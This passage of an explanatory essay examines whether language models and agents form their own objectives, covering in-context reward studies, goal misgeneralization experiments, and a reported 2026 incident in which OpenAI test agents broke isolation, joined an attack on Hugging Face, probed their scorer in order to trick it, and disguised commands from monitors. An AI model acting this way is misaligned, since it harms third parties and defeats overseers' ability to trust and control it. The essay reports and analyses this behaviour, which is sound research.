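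Ordinary language models can also appear to learn from reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical score after each answer and included all earlier answers and scores in the next prompt. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the same model had assigned the scores. Song and colleagues conclude that the model can optimize a reward while in use.

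A rising curve doesn't establish this, because the model may be improving for another reason. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, therefore altered the rewards given to six models on four benchmarks. Reversing, randomizing or omitting the rewards barely changed the improvement, even when the prompt told the model to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records of earlier attempts also worked as well as real ones. These results resemble Min and colleagues' finding that random labels barely hurt their models' performance, and suggest that much of the benefit of a record of earlier attempts comes from showing the model what kind of input and answer to expect.

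Kwon and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, in which the prompt contains raw attempts and their rewards. Their result can't hold for every task, because language models can evidently use rewards when nothing else is informative. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' casinos, the model could find the better slot machine only from its payoffs.

| Learner | What guides it within the task | What happens when the reward is bad or missing |
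|---|---|---|
| The bandit networks that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 | Its reward | Without the reward as an input, it falls to chance |
| Shah and colleagues' agent with a partner | The partner's path | It follows a wrong partner and keeps losing points |
| The language models that Kwon and colleagues tested | Mostly something other than reward | It improves about as much as before |

These learners could all behave as they do without having objectives of their own. They rely on whatever was useful in training, and only the first kind relies mainly on reward.

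Examples in a prompt can also give a model an unintended aim without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, and the model was to ask for their values and then answer. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first. Since its weights had not changed, this aim would disappear when the prompt was removed.

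In 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that a prompt full of narrowly harmful examples can make language models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. As with fine-tuning on insecure code, the examples may only bring out a character that the model could already portray. The result is therefore evidence of how far a prompt can change a model's behavior, but not that the model has gained a new objective.

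### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran thousands of agents, language models that use computers over many steps, through a test of hacking ability. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

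The agents already had a way to produce the answers. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding solutions or getting credentials that others could use.

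The agents' behavior looks more like the pursuit of a goal than the CoinRun agent's running to the right does, because they worked for days, tried several routes to the same end and changed their plans when they learned something new. But if their goal was a passing score, it may not have differed from the one training selected for. The CoinRun agent earned little reward in the new levels, whereas these agents were trying to score well. If their training had rewarded high marks from automated scorers, the fault would lie in the base objective, which only approximated what OpenAI wanted. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so its findings don't show whether the base objective was at fault or the agents had learned an objective that departed from the reward.

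A passing score also doesn't explain everything the agents did, since some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls this "peer altruism" and reports that agents often pressed each other to accept such sacrifices. The agents that took these risks may have been pursuing the group's success or responding to the requests in their context, much as the agent with the spheres followed its partner. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model involved, which would have been the obvious way to distinguish these explanations. The agents' stated reasons help, but they may not fully explain what produced the actions.

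*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against inferring misalignment from a bad action alone, because researchers who looked more closely at worrying behavior have largely found benign explanations. This is a reason to vary the circumstances, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did in a large study of other unsanctioned behavior by AI models. Stronger incentives led to more of this behavior on average, as one would expect from a system pursuing a goal, but clarifying or changing the instructions mattered about as much. The institute considers this partial evidence of real misalignment in those situations, with many questions still open. The results also suggest that what a model pursues depends partly on its instructions, not only on its weights.

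### What a test before release can miss

In the formula choice = *f*(θ, *h*), freezing the weights fixes θ, but the history *h* keeps growing as long as someone uses the model. Testers see only the choices that follow the histories they test, and, as with the records of a monkey's trials, there are far too many possible histories to test them all. A test of a model's initial behavior therefore covers only part of what the model may later do.

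In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Testing the agent for only 25 steps would have revealed little wrong. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem, because the agent then also practised without monsters.

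Another of their agents kept updating its weights as it acted. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first it was too clumsy to do any damage, so an early test would have found it harmless. As it improved, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, it never recovered.

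Testers can run longer tests, give false feedback, supply a misleading partner or let agents interact. An OpenAI agent tested alone would have found no messages to answer. Such tests should examine what a model learns from each experience as well as its performance, but someone still has to think of the experiences beforehand. Developers can also erase the context after each task, but this removes useful learning too. Erasing the context would not have been enough in July, because the agents' messages remained available to others after the agents had stopped.

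Monitoring during use can catch some of what earlier tests miss. In a network like the Sokoban player, a monitor might read a plan before the network carries it out, though in the chess network an internal plan did not always determine the move. To monitor agents, developers mostly rely on records of their actions and reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made one command look like another. These cases were small trials, but a monitor can't rely on records that the agents can change.
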